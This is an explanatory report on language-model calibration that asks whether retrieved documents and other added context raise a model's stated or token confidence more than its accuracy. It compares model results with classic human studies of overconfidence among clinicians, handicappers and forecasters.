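# Does more context make language models more confident without making them more accurate?

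## What does it mean for a model's confidence to outrun its accuracy?

Overconfidence is the amount by which a judge's confidence exceeds the share of their judgments that turn out right. Psychologists have measured it in people since the 1960s. In some of their best-known results, clinicians and other experts who received more facts about a case often grew surer of their judgments without making better ones. In Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment, participants received the facts in instalments. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many questions with documents, search results or a long conversation in their input. Experiments can settle whether this extra material raises the models' confidence more than their accuracy, provided the experimenters measure the right thing.

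A language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its context is all the text it has received or produced before it answers, including the question, any documents or worked examples, the earlier conversation, and any reasoning it has written out. Any other information it can use comes from training.

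In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a separate program finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. A search agent is a model that searches the web or a database itself, reads the results and searches again, so what enters its context depends on the searches it chooses.

Added context may or may not help a model answer a question. Suppose someone asks in which year two countries signed a treaty. A supporting passage contains the right year, while a misleading passage supports a wrong one. A related but unhelpful passage discusses the treaty without dating it, and an irrelevant passage has nothing to do with it. A sensible reader would become more confident after finding the year in a good source, but a page of football results would not change their confidence.

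### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how likely its answer is to be right. The probability it gives, usually as a number from 0 to 100, is its stated confidence.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) combines these probabilities with a geometric mean, so that long answers don't get low scores merely because they are long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of the square root of 0.36, or 60%.

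Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how often its answers agree, without asking it for a confidence score or having access to its probabilities. If seven of ten replies give the same answer, the confidence in that answer counts as 70%.

Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence, but companies often withhold token probabilities, so studies of the strongest models mostly rely on stated confidence. Different measures of confidence may not match, so a finding about one may not apply to the others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement, stated confidence and a token-based score for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the token-based score), while stated confidence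 was best for choosing which answers to keep. However, 50 questions were too few to establish any of these differences firmly.

### Accuracy, calibration and the overconfidence gap

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated judge gives answers at 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. A calibrated judge's average confidence therefore equals its accuracy. For example, if it gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 100 at 90%, it gets 70 of the first group and 90 of the second right. That is 160 out of 200, or 80%, which is also its average confidence.

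The rest of this report uses equality between average confidence and accuracy as its benchmark. By that standard, rising confidence is a fault only when accuracy does not rise with it. If a document raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, for example, average confidence should also rise by 20 points.

The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. An invented example with ten questions illustrates how the gap differs from the other measures in use. A model answers the questions from memory, then again with documents in its context.

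| | Answers | Confidence | Correct | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 5 | 40% | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Without documents | 5 | 60% | 4 of 5 | −20 |
| With documents | 5 | 70% | 3 of 5 | +10 |
| With documents | 5 | 90% | 4 of 5 | +10 |

Without documents, the model answers 6 of 10 questions correctly with an average confidence of 50%, so the gap (confidence minus accuracy) is −10 points. With documents, it answers 7 correctly with an average confidence of 80%, so the gap is +10. Confidence rises by 30 points and accuracy by 10, so confidence outruns accuracy by 20 points, which equals the change in the gap.

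Most papers report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average absolute difference between a bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In the example, each confidence level forms its own bin. Without documents, half the answers are in a bin that is off by 0 points and half are in a bin that is off by 20, so the ECE is 10 points. With documents, every bin is off by 10 points, so the ECE is again 10 points. Someone who looked only at ECE would conclude that the documents made no difference.

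Two other measures appear throughout the literature. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and in the example the score improves slightly, from 0.22 to 0.21. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and in the example AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.62. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so adding 20 points to every confidence would not change it.

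Real data also show that ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.24 on a test of spotting false answers, where its average confidence was 24 points above its accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 had the same ECE on reading-comprehension questions, where its average confidence was 22 points below its accuracy.

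The gap can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model with an overall gap of only 2.7 points, but on one group of 270 items its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 23 points. The gap should therefore be reported alongside the ECE. The gap's absolute value never exceeds the ECE, and *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that when the two are equal, all the error is in the same direction.

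A case from mathematics illustrates all four measures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, put a probability on each, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine, or 10.3%. The gap is 51 points, and the ECE is nearly the same, at 0.513, because every bin was overconfident. The Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 that a probability of 50% on every problem would have produced. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, so the model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it resolved than to those it didn't. Some of the 51-point gap comes from selection, since the model kept only problems it had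 rated at 50% or above, and keeping the highest of a set of noisy estimates tends to keep the overestimates.

### Better accuracy improves the scores by itself

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question, whatever is in its context. It gets 60% right from memory and 80% right with documents. With documents, its ECE drops from 30 points to 10 and its Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17, although its confidence is the same. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas for this case. If a model has the same confidence *q* on every answer and accuracy *a*, its ECE is |*a* − *q*| and its Brier score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). When the model is overconfident and *q* is above one half, both scores fall as accuracy rises.

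Differences in accuracy can distort comparisons of calibration between models. Among small and large versions of open models (those whose weights anyone can download) from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, controlling for accuracy reversed the verdict on which was better calibrated in up to 53% of cases, depending on the method. The same problem arises when comparing one model with and without documents. A lower ECE may mean that the documents made the model's answers more accurate while its confidence stayed the same. The overconfidence gap would also shrink in that case, so a study has to report confidence and accuracy separately to show which one changed.

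One of their remedies is to compare confidence only on questions with the same outcome in both conditions, right both times or wrong both times. This helps locate a change, but it cannot replace measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated judge might be 50% confident and right half the time, then 80% confident and right 80% of the time after reading some good documents. On the questions the judge still gets wrong, confidence has risen by 30 points even though the judge is still calibrated.

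### Overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, fixing the analysis plan in advance. They recorded how confident 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, said they were on six sets of questions. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a gap of nine points.

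The average includes both overconfidence and underconfidence. On logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86%, but its accuracy was 36%. On science trivia, the stated confidence of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was 83%, and its accuracy was 98%.

Logic puzzles and trivia differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The test gives the model an American's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. In the hardest version, within one year, the models stated 34.2% when the real figure was 9.6%. In the easiest, within 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the real figure was 92.0%. Accuracy therefore rose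 by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46.

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is statistical and does not assume that whoever is answering is vain. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder or easier, confidence changes less than accuracy does. As a result, confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

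Models differ greatly in how well their confidence adjusts to difficulty. Michael and colleagues regressed the gap between confidence and accuracy in LifeEval on difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it does not change with difficulty. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17, while the ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996. Memory accounts for part of the difference, since an automated check found strong signs of the actual life tables in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect remained after the researchers excluded every response with any such sign.

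Newer models are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their chance of completing a command-line task before they began. All of them predicted less success on the harder of two benchmarks, but their actual success fell further, so the gap between predicted and actual success grew by two to three points (from 13 to 15 for GLM-5.2, and from 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B). On questions about unfamiliar cultures, most of the models in *MSQA* (2026) were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence.

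Overconfidence is far from universal among the 2026 models, though. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released around the same time, had a Brier score of 0.367, about twice the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

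Overconfidence can vary widely even within a single model family. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, but its Ultra version's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 51 points on the open conjectures. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a gap of 15.6 points on financial document work, with an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%.

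### Context changes how hard a question is

Sánchez's experiment also shows why the hard-easy effect complicates research on context. Six models from 2026 answered the same 41 questions, three times each, by searching a folder with their own commands. The folder held either only the documents needed for the answer or those documents and many others. All six models were less accurate with the larger folder, by 4 to 18 points.

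Confidence fell less than accuracy did. Among answers that came with a confidence number, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence fell by less than 1 point while its accuracy fell by 4, so the gap between them grew from about 16 points to 19. For Anthropic's Fable 5, confidence fell by about 4 points and accuracy by 9, and the gap grew from 2 to 8. The grading program rejected some correct answers that used an unlisted spelling or abbreviation, so the measured gaps are larger than the real ones.

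The gap between confidence and accuracy was thus larger when there were more documents to search. But searching more documents was also a harder task, and harder tasks widen the gap anyway. A supporting passage should narrow the gap because it makes the question easier, and if the model is underconfident on that easier question, the passage can appear to be the cause. Neither result would show that information itself inflates confidence. Michael and colleagues avoided varying the amount of context in their own test because nobody knows in advance how each added piece affects the difficulty.

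The cause of the gap hardly matters to someone relying on the answer, because answers given with 98% confidence are misleading if only 79% of them are right. The cause does affect the comparison with Oskamp's clinicians, whose accuracy stayed about level as their confidence rose.

### The same answer can have very different confidence

A model's measured confidence can change even when the question and the answer stay the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets and state their confidence. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked right or wrong the same, and measured the answer's token confidence after different preceding texts, including the bare question and the full prompt that had produced the answer, which told the model to give a short guess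 and a probability.

Average token confidence was 0.149 when measured after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. The first measurement was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs, and the second was above accuracy in all 20. A researcher looking at the same answers could have called the models underconfident using the first measurement or overconfident using the second.

Kim and Kang mainly compared token confidence with stated confidence. After the bare question, the two differed in ECE by 0.304 on average. Changing the preceding text shifted that difference by 0.287, about its own size. In AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189. In 8 of the 20 pairings, the better-calibrated measure became the worse one, and the statistical intervals supported the reversal. The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757, which a change of scale alone could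 not cause, because AUROC depends on how confidence ranks the answers. The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

Most of the shift in expected calibration error (ECE) came from the instruction to reply with only a short guess. That makes sense if a chat model would normally answer a bare question with a full sentence, because a two-word answer would then be unlikely even when the model knows the fact. When the questions were multiple-choice and both prompts asked for just the letter, ECE shifted by 0.057 or less for four of the five models.

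Kim and Kang added no documents to the prompts and tested no closed models. But retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning also put more text before the answer. Michael and colleagues ran into this when they tried to use token probabilities. Once the model's reasoning ends with "therefore C", a high probability for the letter C shows little about whether C is right. Abstention, in which a system declines to answer because the evidence is too weak, has the same problem if it depends on a threshold of token confidence, because the right threshold for one prompt may be badly wrong for another.

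Stated confidence is also unstable. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models in Kim and Kang's study stated 11 points more confidence in the standard form of a correct answer than in an equally correct alternative. The chat models in Michael and colleagues' study wrote a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, so a shift of two or three points may reflect a few answers moving from one round number to the next.

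### What a fair test must hold constant

The same model has to answer the same questions with and without the added text, and every question has to be counted, including those the model refuses. Context may change which questions a model refuses, and models tend to refuse the difficult ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% because dropping refusals would have inflated the scores of the models that refuse most.

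The instruction, the form of the answer and the request for confidence must also stay the same. If the prompt includes "answer briefly" in one condition and "answer from the documents below" in the other, the wording has changed along with the context, and Kim and Kang's results suggest that the wording alone could account for a large difference in token confidence. The rule for marking answers must stay the same too. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contained it, measured accuracy on three of their datasets fell from 49% to 39%, even though the models' answers were the same.

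Difficulty is the hardest thing to control, because good context is supposed to make questions easier. One approach is to compare the change in the gap between confidence and accuracy with the change the hard-easy effect would produce for the same change in accuracy. This requires questions of graded difficulty, like those in LifeEval. A more direct approach is to add text that doesn't change accuracy, such as an irrelevant passage or a related but unhelpful one, of the same length as the useful documents. A calibrated judge's average confidence would then stay the same. If the model's confidence rises anyway, a change in difficulty cannot be the reason.

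## What did the studies of clinicians, handicappers and other judges find?

Stuart Oskamp ran a similar test in 1965. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, he gave judges more and more material about one person, and their accuracy barely changed.

Only eight of his 32 judges were clinical psychologists, and the rest were students. The judges read a person's case file in four chronological instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the person, each with five options, and estimated how likely their answers were to be right.

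| Instalments read | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 |

By the end, the average judge expected to have about 13 of the 25 answers right but had seven. The judges also changed their answers less often as they received more material, so the later instalments mostly made them more confident in the answers they had already chosen.

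Most of the 32 judges in the experiment were not clinicians, and they answered questions about the personality of a fairly normal person. Later accounts often make the experiment sound more clinical than it was. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999), a CIA text for intelligence analysts, calls all the judges psychologists. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) describes them as clinicians diagnosing a patient.

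The main weakness of the experiment is that the judges' final accuracy of 27.8% was not significantly better than the 20% expected from guessing. The file may have contained very little that helped answer the questions. If so, the judges still had no good reason to become more confident, but Oskamp's results only show what happens when people read a lot of unhelpful material about a case. The judges may also have assumed that nobody would give them a long file unless it was informative, which would be a mistake about the file more than about their own abilities.

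The study has two smaller problems. All 25 questions were about the same person, so an unusual case could have distorted the results. The judges also answered the same questions four times, so some of the added confidence may have come from repeating an answer.

### A modern version with more cases

Hong and colleagues used a similar design with 86 American undergraduates. Each student saw six hypothetical patients, whose symptoms appeared in three stages. At every stage the student chose one of four diseases and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%. Three physicians had checked the cases, and those that proved too easy or too hard in a pilot study had been removed.

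The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 15 points at the first stage to 19 at the second and 21 at the third. The gap grew in Oskamp's study too, but by 18 points, and the six-point increase here was not statistically significant. Accuracy didn't change reliably between stages either, even though the later symptoms were supposed to make the diseases easier to tell apart.

Access to reference material mattered much more. One group of students read nothing, one studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, and one could consult a sheet throughout the task. At the last stage, the gap was 23 points for the students who had read nothing, 37 for those who had studied the sheet briefly and only 3 for those who could still consult it.

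Lower accuracy explains part of the difference. The students who had studied the sheet briefly were nine points less accurate than those who had read nothing, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 16 points larger, so their confidence must have been about seven points higher. In a second experiment with the same students, accuracy no longer differed reliably between the groups, but the gap was still 12 points larger for those who had studied the sheet briefly than for those who had read nothing.

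In that second experiment, the students could also ask for more symptoms. After the first stage, the brief readers, who were also more confident, asked 42% of the time, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. Students who kept the sheet at hand showed neither effect, so the amount of information alone is unlikely to explain the results.

### Horse races and ball games

The best-known study of experts concerns handicappers, who estimate racehorses' chances for betting. The psychologist Paul Slovic described it in a talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973). He showed eight experienced handicappers a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since its last race. Each handicapper chose the five variables he would want if limited to that number, then did the same for 10, 20 and 40.

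According to the Center for the Study of Intelligence, the handicappers then received real data on 40 past races, with the horses and races disguised. They predicted the first five finishers in each race four times, using 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables, and gave their confidence each time.

*Additional information*, a text on decision-making, reports that the handicappers picked an average of 17% of the winners whether they had 5, 10 or 40 variables. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have picked 10%. Their confidence rose from 19% with five variables to 24% with ten and over 30% with forty, so they went from being almost perfectly calibrated to being at least 13 percentage points overconfident.

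These judges did better than chance, so the study avoids the main weakness of Oskamp's. But they chose the variables they considered most useful first, so it makes sense that accuracy stopped improving with later batches. Surprisingly, the extra variables still made them more confident.

Although average accuracy stayed flat, three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. These differences may be luck, because a handicapper who picks the winner 17% of the time gets about seven right in 40 races, and chance could easily add or subtract two. The rise in confidence is harder to attribute to luck, since it occurred in all eight.

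Slovic also tested whether the handicappers were consistent by having them judge races a second time, according to the part of his talk reproduced in a blog post, *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020). They often changed their choice of winner and the order of the other horses, and did so more when they had more variables. The extra information therefore made them less consistent but more confident. If the additional variables contained any useful signal, the added inconsistency may have cancelled it out.

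*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) also found, in three studies, that judges' confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more relevant information. In one of the studies, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), college football experts predicted the results of games without knowing the names of the schools, so they couldn't simply remember who had won.

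In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), Hall, Ariss and Todorov had people predict basketball games from performance statistics, with or without the team names. People who knew the names were more confident and less accurate. Since everyone had the statistics, knowing the names must have led people to use the statistics less well. This goes further than the results of Oskamp and Slovic, whose judges gained confidence without losing accuracy on average.

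Hall and colleagues also ran an experiment with real betting. Fans who knew the team names earned less money but still believed that the names improved their predictions. Mistakes cost these fans money, so their belief can't be explained by the careless confidence ratings people sometimes give when nothing depends on them.

### Forecasters whose confidence kept pace

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a three-year forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions about world events, such as whether a particular cardinal would become the next pope. Forecasters gave a probability for every possible outcome and could change their forecasts until the question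 closed. Moore and colleagues used the highest probability in each forecast as the measure of the forecaster's confidence.

On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and 63.3% accurate, a gap of 2.1 points (the paper's abstract reports overconfidence of 3%). Confidence was 59.0% and accuracy was 57.0% in the first month of the tournament, compared with 76.4% and 76.1% in the last month of the third year.

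The questions changed over the three years, so Moore and colleagues also followed each question towards its closing date. Confidence and accuracy rose together, with confidence slightly higher throughout. The forecasters did worst when they claimed to be certain, which they did in 7.8% of forecasts. Those forecasts came true only 84% of the time. Very confident forecasts were least accurate soon after a question opened, when the forecasters had the least information. In Oskamp's experiment, by contrast, the gap between confidence and accuracy was smallest at the beginning.

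But Moore and colleagues didn't control what the forecasters read. A question about whether something will happen by June becomes easier as June approaches, because less time is left for surprises. Forecasters can tell this from a calendar, whereas Oskamp's judges had no comparable sign of how much easier their questions had become. The hard-easy effect should also have shrunk the gap as the questions got easier, but a small gap persisted. The incoming news may have inflated confidence slightly while the approaching deadline narrowed the gap, and the data can't separate the two effects.

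In the tournament, Moore and colleagues also randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to get either no training or an hour of training in probability that included a warning about overconfidence.

| Forecasters | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
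| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

(Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

Team members shared news, forecasts and reasons, so they had more information than forecasters working alone. Among untrained forecasters, those in teams were 2.2 points more accurate but only 0.9 points more confident than those working alone, so they were less overconfident. However, the teams also got advice on challenging one another's arguments, which may have helped as much as the information did.

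The results of a laboratory experiment departed further from Oskamp's pattern. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people to predict a quantity by giving a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, with a 5% chance that the truth lay below the range and a 5% chance that it lay above. People's ranges were too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence. When people had more information, they gave wider ranges and made more accurate predictions, and both changes reduced their overconfidence.

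These people became less certain as they learned more, whereas perfect judges would normally give narrower ranges when they have better information. The people had started with ranges that were much too narrow, and they may have realized from the additional information how many things could affect the answer. Peterson and Pitz also found that people made more extreme predictions when they knew less.

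### Studying solved examples

In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) expected that people who studied a few solved examples of an impossible task would mistake accidental patterns for rules and become overconfident. The results of their eight experiments repeatedly contradicted this expectation.

In the first experiment, people studied ten handwriting samples for five minutes, half from Americans and half from Europeans. One group saw the samples labeled with the writers' origins, and the other saw the same samples unlabeled. Both groups then judged ten new samples and stated the probability that each judgment was right. Later experiments used the same plan with stomach ulcers (malignant or benign), stock charts (up or down), horse races (which of three horses won) and children's drawings (European or Asian). The drawings were used twice, the second time with a warning that the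 task might be impossible.

| Task | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels | Confidence without labels | Confidence with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 53.3% | 77.0% | 64.5% | 74.5% |
| Ulcers | 58.5% | 76.3% | 59.9% | 70.2% |
| Stocks | 44.0% | 49.3% | 67.1% | 64.3% |
| Horse races | 39.1% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 60.3% |
| Drawings | 52.3% | 54.1% | 67.7% | 66.7% |
| Drawings, with warning | 45.6% | 57.7% | 62.7% | 63.1% |

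The researchers had chosen handwriting samples that an earlier group could barely tell apart, but people learned to distinguish them. The same happened with the ulcers. On these two tasks, labels raised confidence by about ten points and accuracy by 18 to 24, so people who saw the labels became slightly underconfident. On the other tasks, confidence either fell or hardly moved. Fischhoff and Slovic concluded that studying solved examples did not change overconfidence, although the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller with labels in all six comparisons.

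The labels didn't produce overconfidence, partly because people were already so overconfident without them. Their average confidence without labels was between 60% and 68% whatever the task. When the warning told people that they could answer 50% for every drawing, only 6 out of 76 did so. A seventh experiment, in which people searched random voting records for districts that predict elections, found no consistent effect of labels either.

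In the eighth experiment, Fischhoff and Slovic gave some participants no examples. Their confidence on four tasks was between 62% and 65%, about the same as for people who had studied unlabelled examples. Understanding the task seems to have been enough to make people feel they could do it. But even one pair of examples could help a lot when there was a rule to learn. A single pair of labelled ulcers raised accuracy to 70.5%, with confidence at 67.3%.

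These experiments are the clearest exception to the idea that any added material makes people more confident. But the assignment to groups was not strictly random, because people chose which session to attend and the session determined their group. The experiments also compared different people, whereas Oskamp's study and Slovic's handicapper study each followed the same people as they learned more.

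### Clinicians across many studies

A 2015 meta-analysis by Miller, Spengler and Spengler combined 36 studies covering 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. More confident clinical judgments were therefore only slightly more likely to be right, but this suggests that clinicians don't fully deserve the reputation Oskamp's experiment gave them for confidence unrelated to accuracy.

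Like AUROC, however, a correlation cannot show whether confidence was too high. It also does not show how one clinician's confidence changes as they learn more about a patient. Oskamp's finding could hold even if the more confident clinicians were usually more accurate.

In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (2026), participants ranging from medical students to board-certified dermatologists diagnosed skin conditions. On ten cases of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, they were 69.2% confident and 62.8% accurate. Across all the cases, groups at every stage of training were overconfident, and the medical students' confidence matched their accuracy least well. Knowledge built up over years of training may therefore improve calibration, though doctors who finish their training also differ from students in other ways.

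### What separates the two groups of results

Whether people could use the information explains much of the difference between these studies. In the tournament and the handwriting and ulcer experiments, the information improved accuracy, and confidence rose by a similar amount or less. In Oskamp's and Slovic's studies, confidence rose even though accuracy didn't improve. People may gain some confidence from any new information, and so look well calibrated when the information is good.

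But this can't be the whole explanation, because useless labels on stock charts and horse races didn't raise confidence. Those labels belonged to other stocks and other races, whereas Oskamp's instalments, Slovic's variables and Hall's team names were all facts about the case people had to judge. People may find it easier to turn such facts into a story about why an answer is right. This is a guess made after seeing the results, since none of the experiments compared the two kinds of information directly. Contradictory information can also make an analyst less confident, as the Center for the Study of Intelligence points out.

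Feedback may not explain why the forecasters were better calibrated than Oskamp's judges. The forecasters regularly saw scores on questions that had closed, while the judges worked through one case whose answers came from a file. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that the scores helped. But forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one, and calibration was already good at the start. If feedback kept confidence in line with accuracy, people should have improved as they got more of it. Perhaps knowing that someone would score their forecasts was enough.

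Training has better support because Moore and colleagues assigned it at random. It cut overconfidence by half or more, mostly by making people less confident, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. However, training doesn't explain why confidence and accuracy rose together, because untrained people working alone were only 4.3 points overconfident and the effects of training didn't change reliably over time.

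The studies also worded their questions differently. Oskamp's judges rated the answers they had chosen, which makes it easy to focus on reasons the answer might be right. The tournament's forecasters had to divide 100% among all the outcomes, so they could raise the probability of one only by lowering that of others. Moore and colleagues chose this format because earlier research had found that it reduced inflated probabilities. Peterson and Pitz asked for a range and got the opposite of Oskamp's result.

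No study tested the same people on the same information with each format, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from the wording. The issue also applies to language models, because researchers usually ask them, as Oskamp asked his judges, how likely the answer they have just chosen is to be right.

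## Do retrieved documents raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy?

In the human studies, confidence tended to rise more than accuracy when people couldn't make good use of the new information. Experiments on language models can test this more directly, because researchers choose what each document contains and can compare a model's confidence and accuracy for each kind of document.

The answer depends heavily on what the documents contain. Supporting passages usually raise accuracy more than confidence. With misleading passages, confidence stays high while accuracy falls sharply. Unhelpful passages make some models more confident and hardly affect others. Nearly all the confidence measurements come from open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2025 or earlier.

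### Supporting passages

*Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 2,206 medical exam questions with four options each. Every question came with an explanation of the right answer, which the researchers used as the supporting passage. For irrelevant passages, they used explanations of unrelated questions. They measured token confidence by scaling the probabilities of the four options to add up to 100% and taking the highest.

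They reported this figure separately for right and wrong answers. Averaging the two, weighted by the share of right and wrong answers, gives a model's average confidence. The table covers five of the models, with the passages placed before the question. Each cell shows average confidence, then accuracy.

| Model | No passage | Supporting | Supporting plus two irrelevant | Three irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
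| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 57% / 52% | 96% / 86% | 96% / 85% | 85% / 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% / 49% | 81% / 89% | 80% / 88% | 59% / 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% / 60% | 81% / 90% | 78% / 86% | 66% / 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% / 38% | 50% / 73% | 51% / 75% | 39% / 32% |
| Meditron 70B | 41% / 36% | 50% / 68% | 52% / 54% | 44% / 36% |

For four of the five models, the supporting passage raised accuracy much more than confidence. Llama 2's accuracy rose 34 points and its confidence only 11, so it went from almost no gap between the two to 22 points of underconfidence. The hard-easy effect would produce this pattern. The exception was Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, whose confidence rose 39 points and accuracy 35, increasing its overconfidence from 5 points to 10.

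The supporting passage helped the other four models little or not at all. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy stayed at about 31%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 59% to 21%, which is worse than guessing. A model that scores below chance when the passage contains the answer probably has trouble with the prompt format. We can therefore learn little from these four models' confidence about how models respond to good evidence.

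*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that supporting passages help. It tested Llama models on English factual questions and Qwen models on Chinese ones, mainly at about 7 billion parameters, and measured confidence by the agreement among a model's 16 answers to each question. On one set of questions in both languages, a single supporting passage among nine unhelpful ones cut the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.026 for Llama and from 0.250 to 0.078 for Qwen.

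Zhou and colleagues also sorted the questions by how reliably each model answered them from memory. With one supporting passage, the models were underconfident on most kinds of question and overconfident only on those they couldn't answer from memory. Adding ten more unhelpful passages, for nineteen in all, hardly changed the Brier scores (0.028 for Llama and 0.075 for Qwen), so one supporting passage was enough to keep confidence close to accuracy.

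### Misleading passages

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison of different kinds of passage. They had models reason step by step, answer a question and state their confidence. Each model saw either a supporting passage alone or the same passage with two others that were both misleading, both related but unhelpful, or both irrelevant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the extra passages.

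The researchers ran this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and on a version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. The table averages the results over four public question datasets and three positions of the supporting passage (first, second or third).

| Passages | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | DeepSeek version: ECE | DeepSeek version: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
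| Plus two related but unhelpful | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Plus two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Plus two misleading | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

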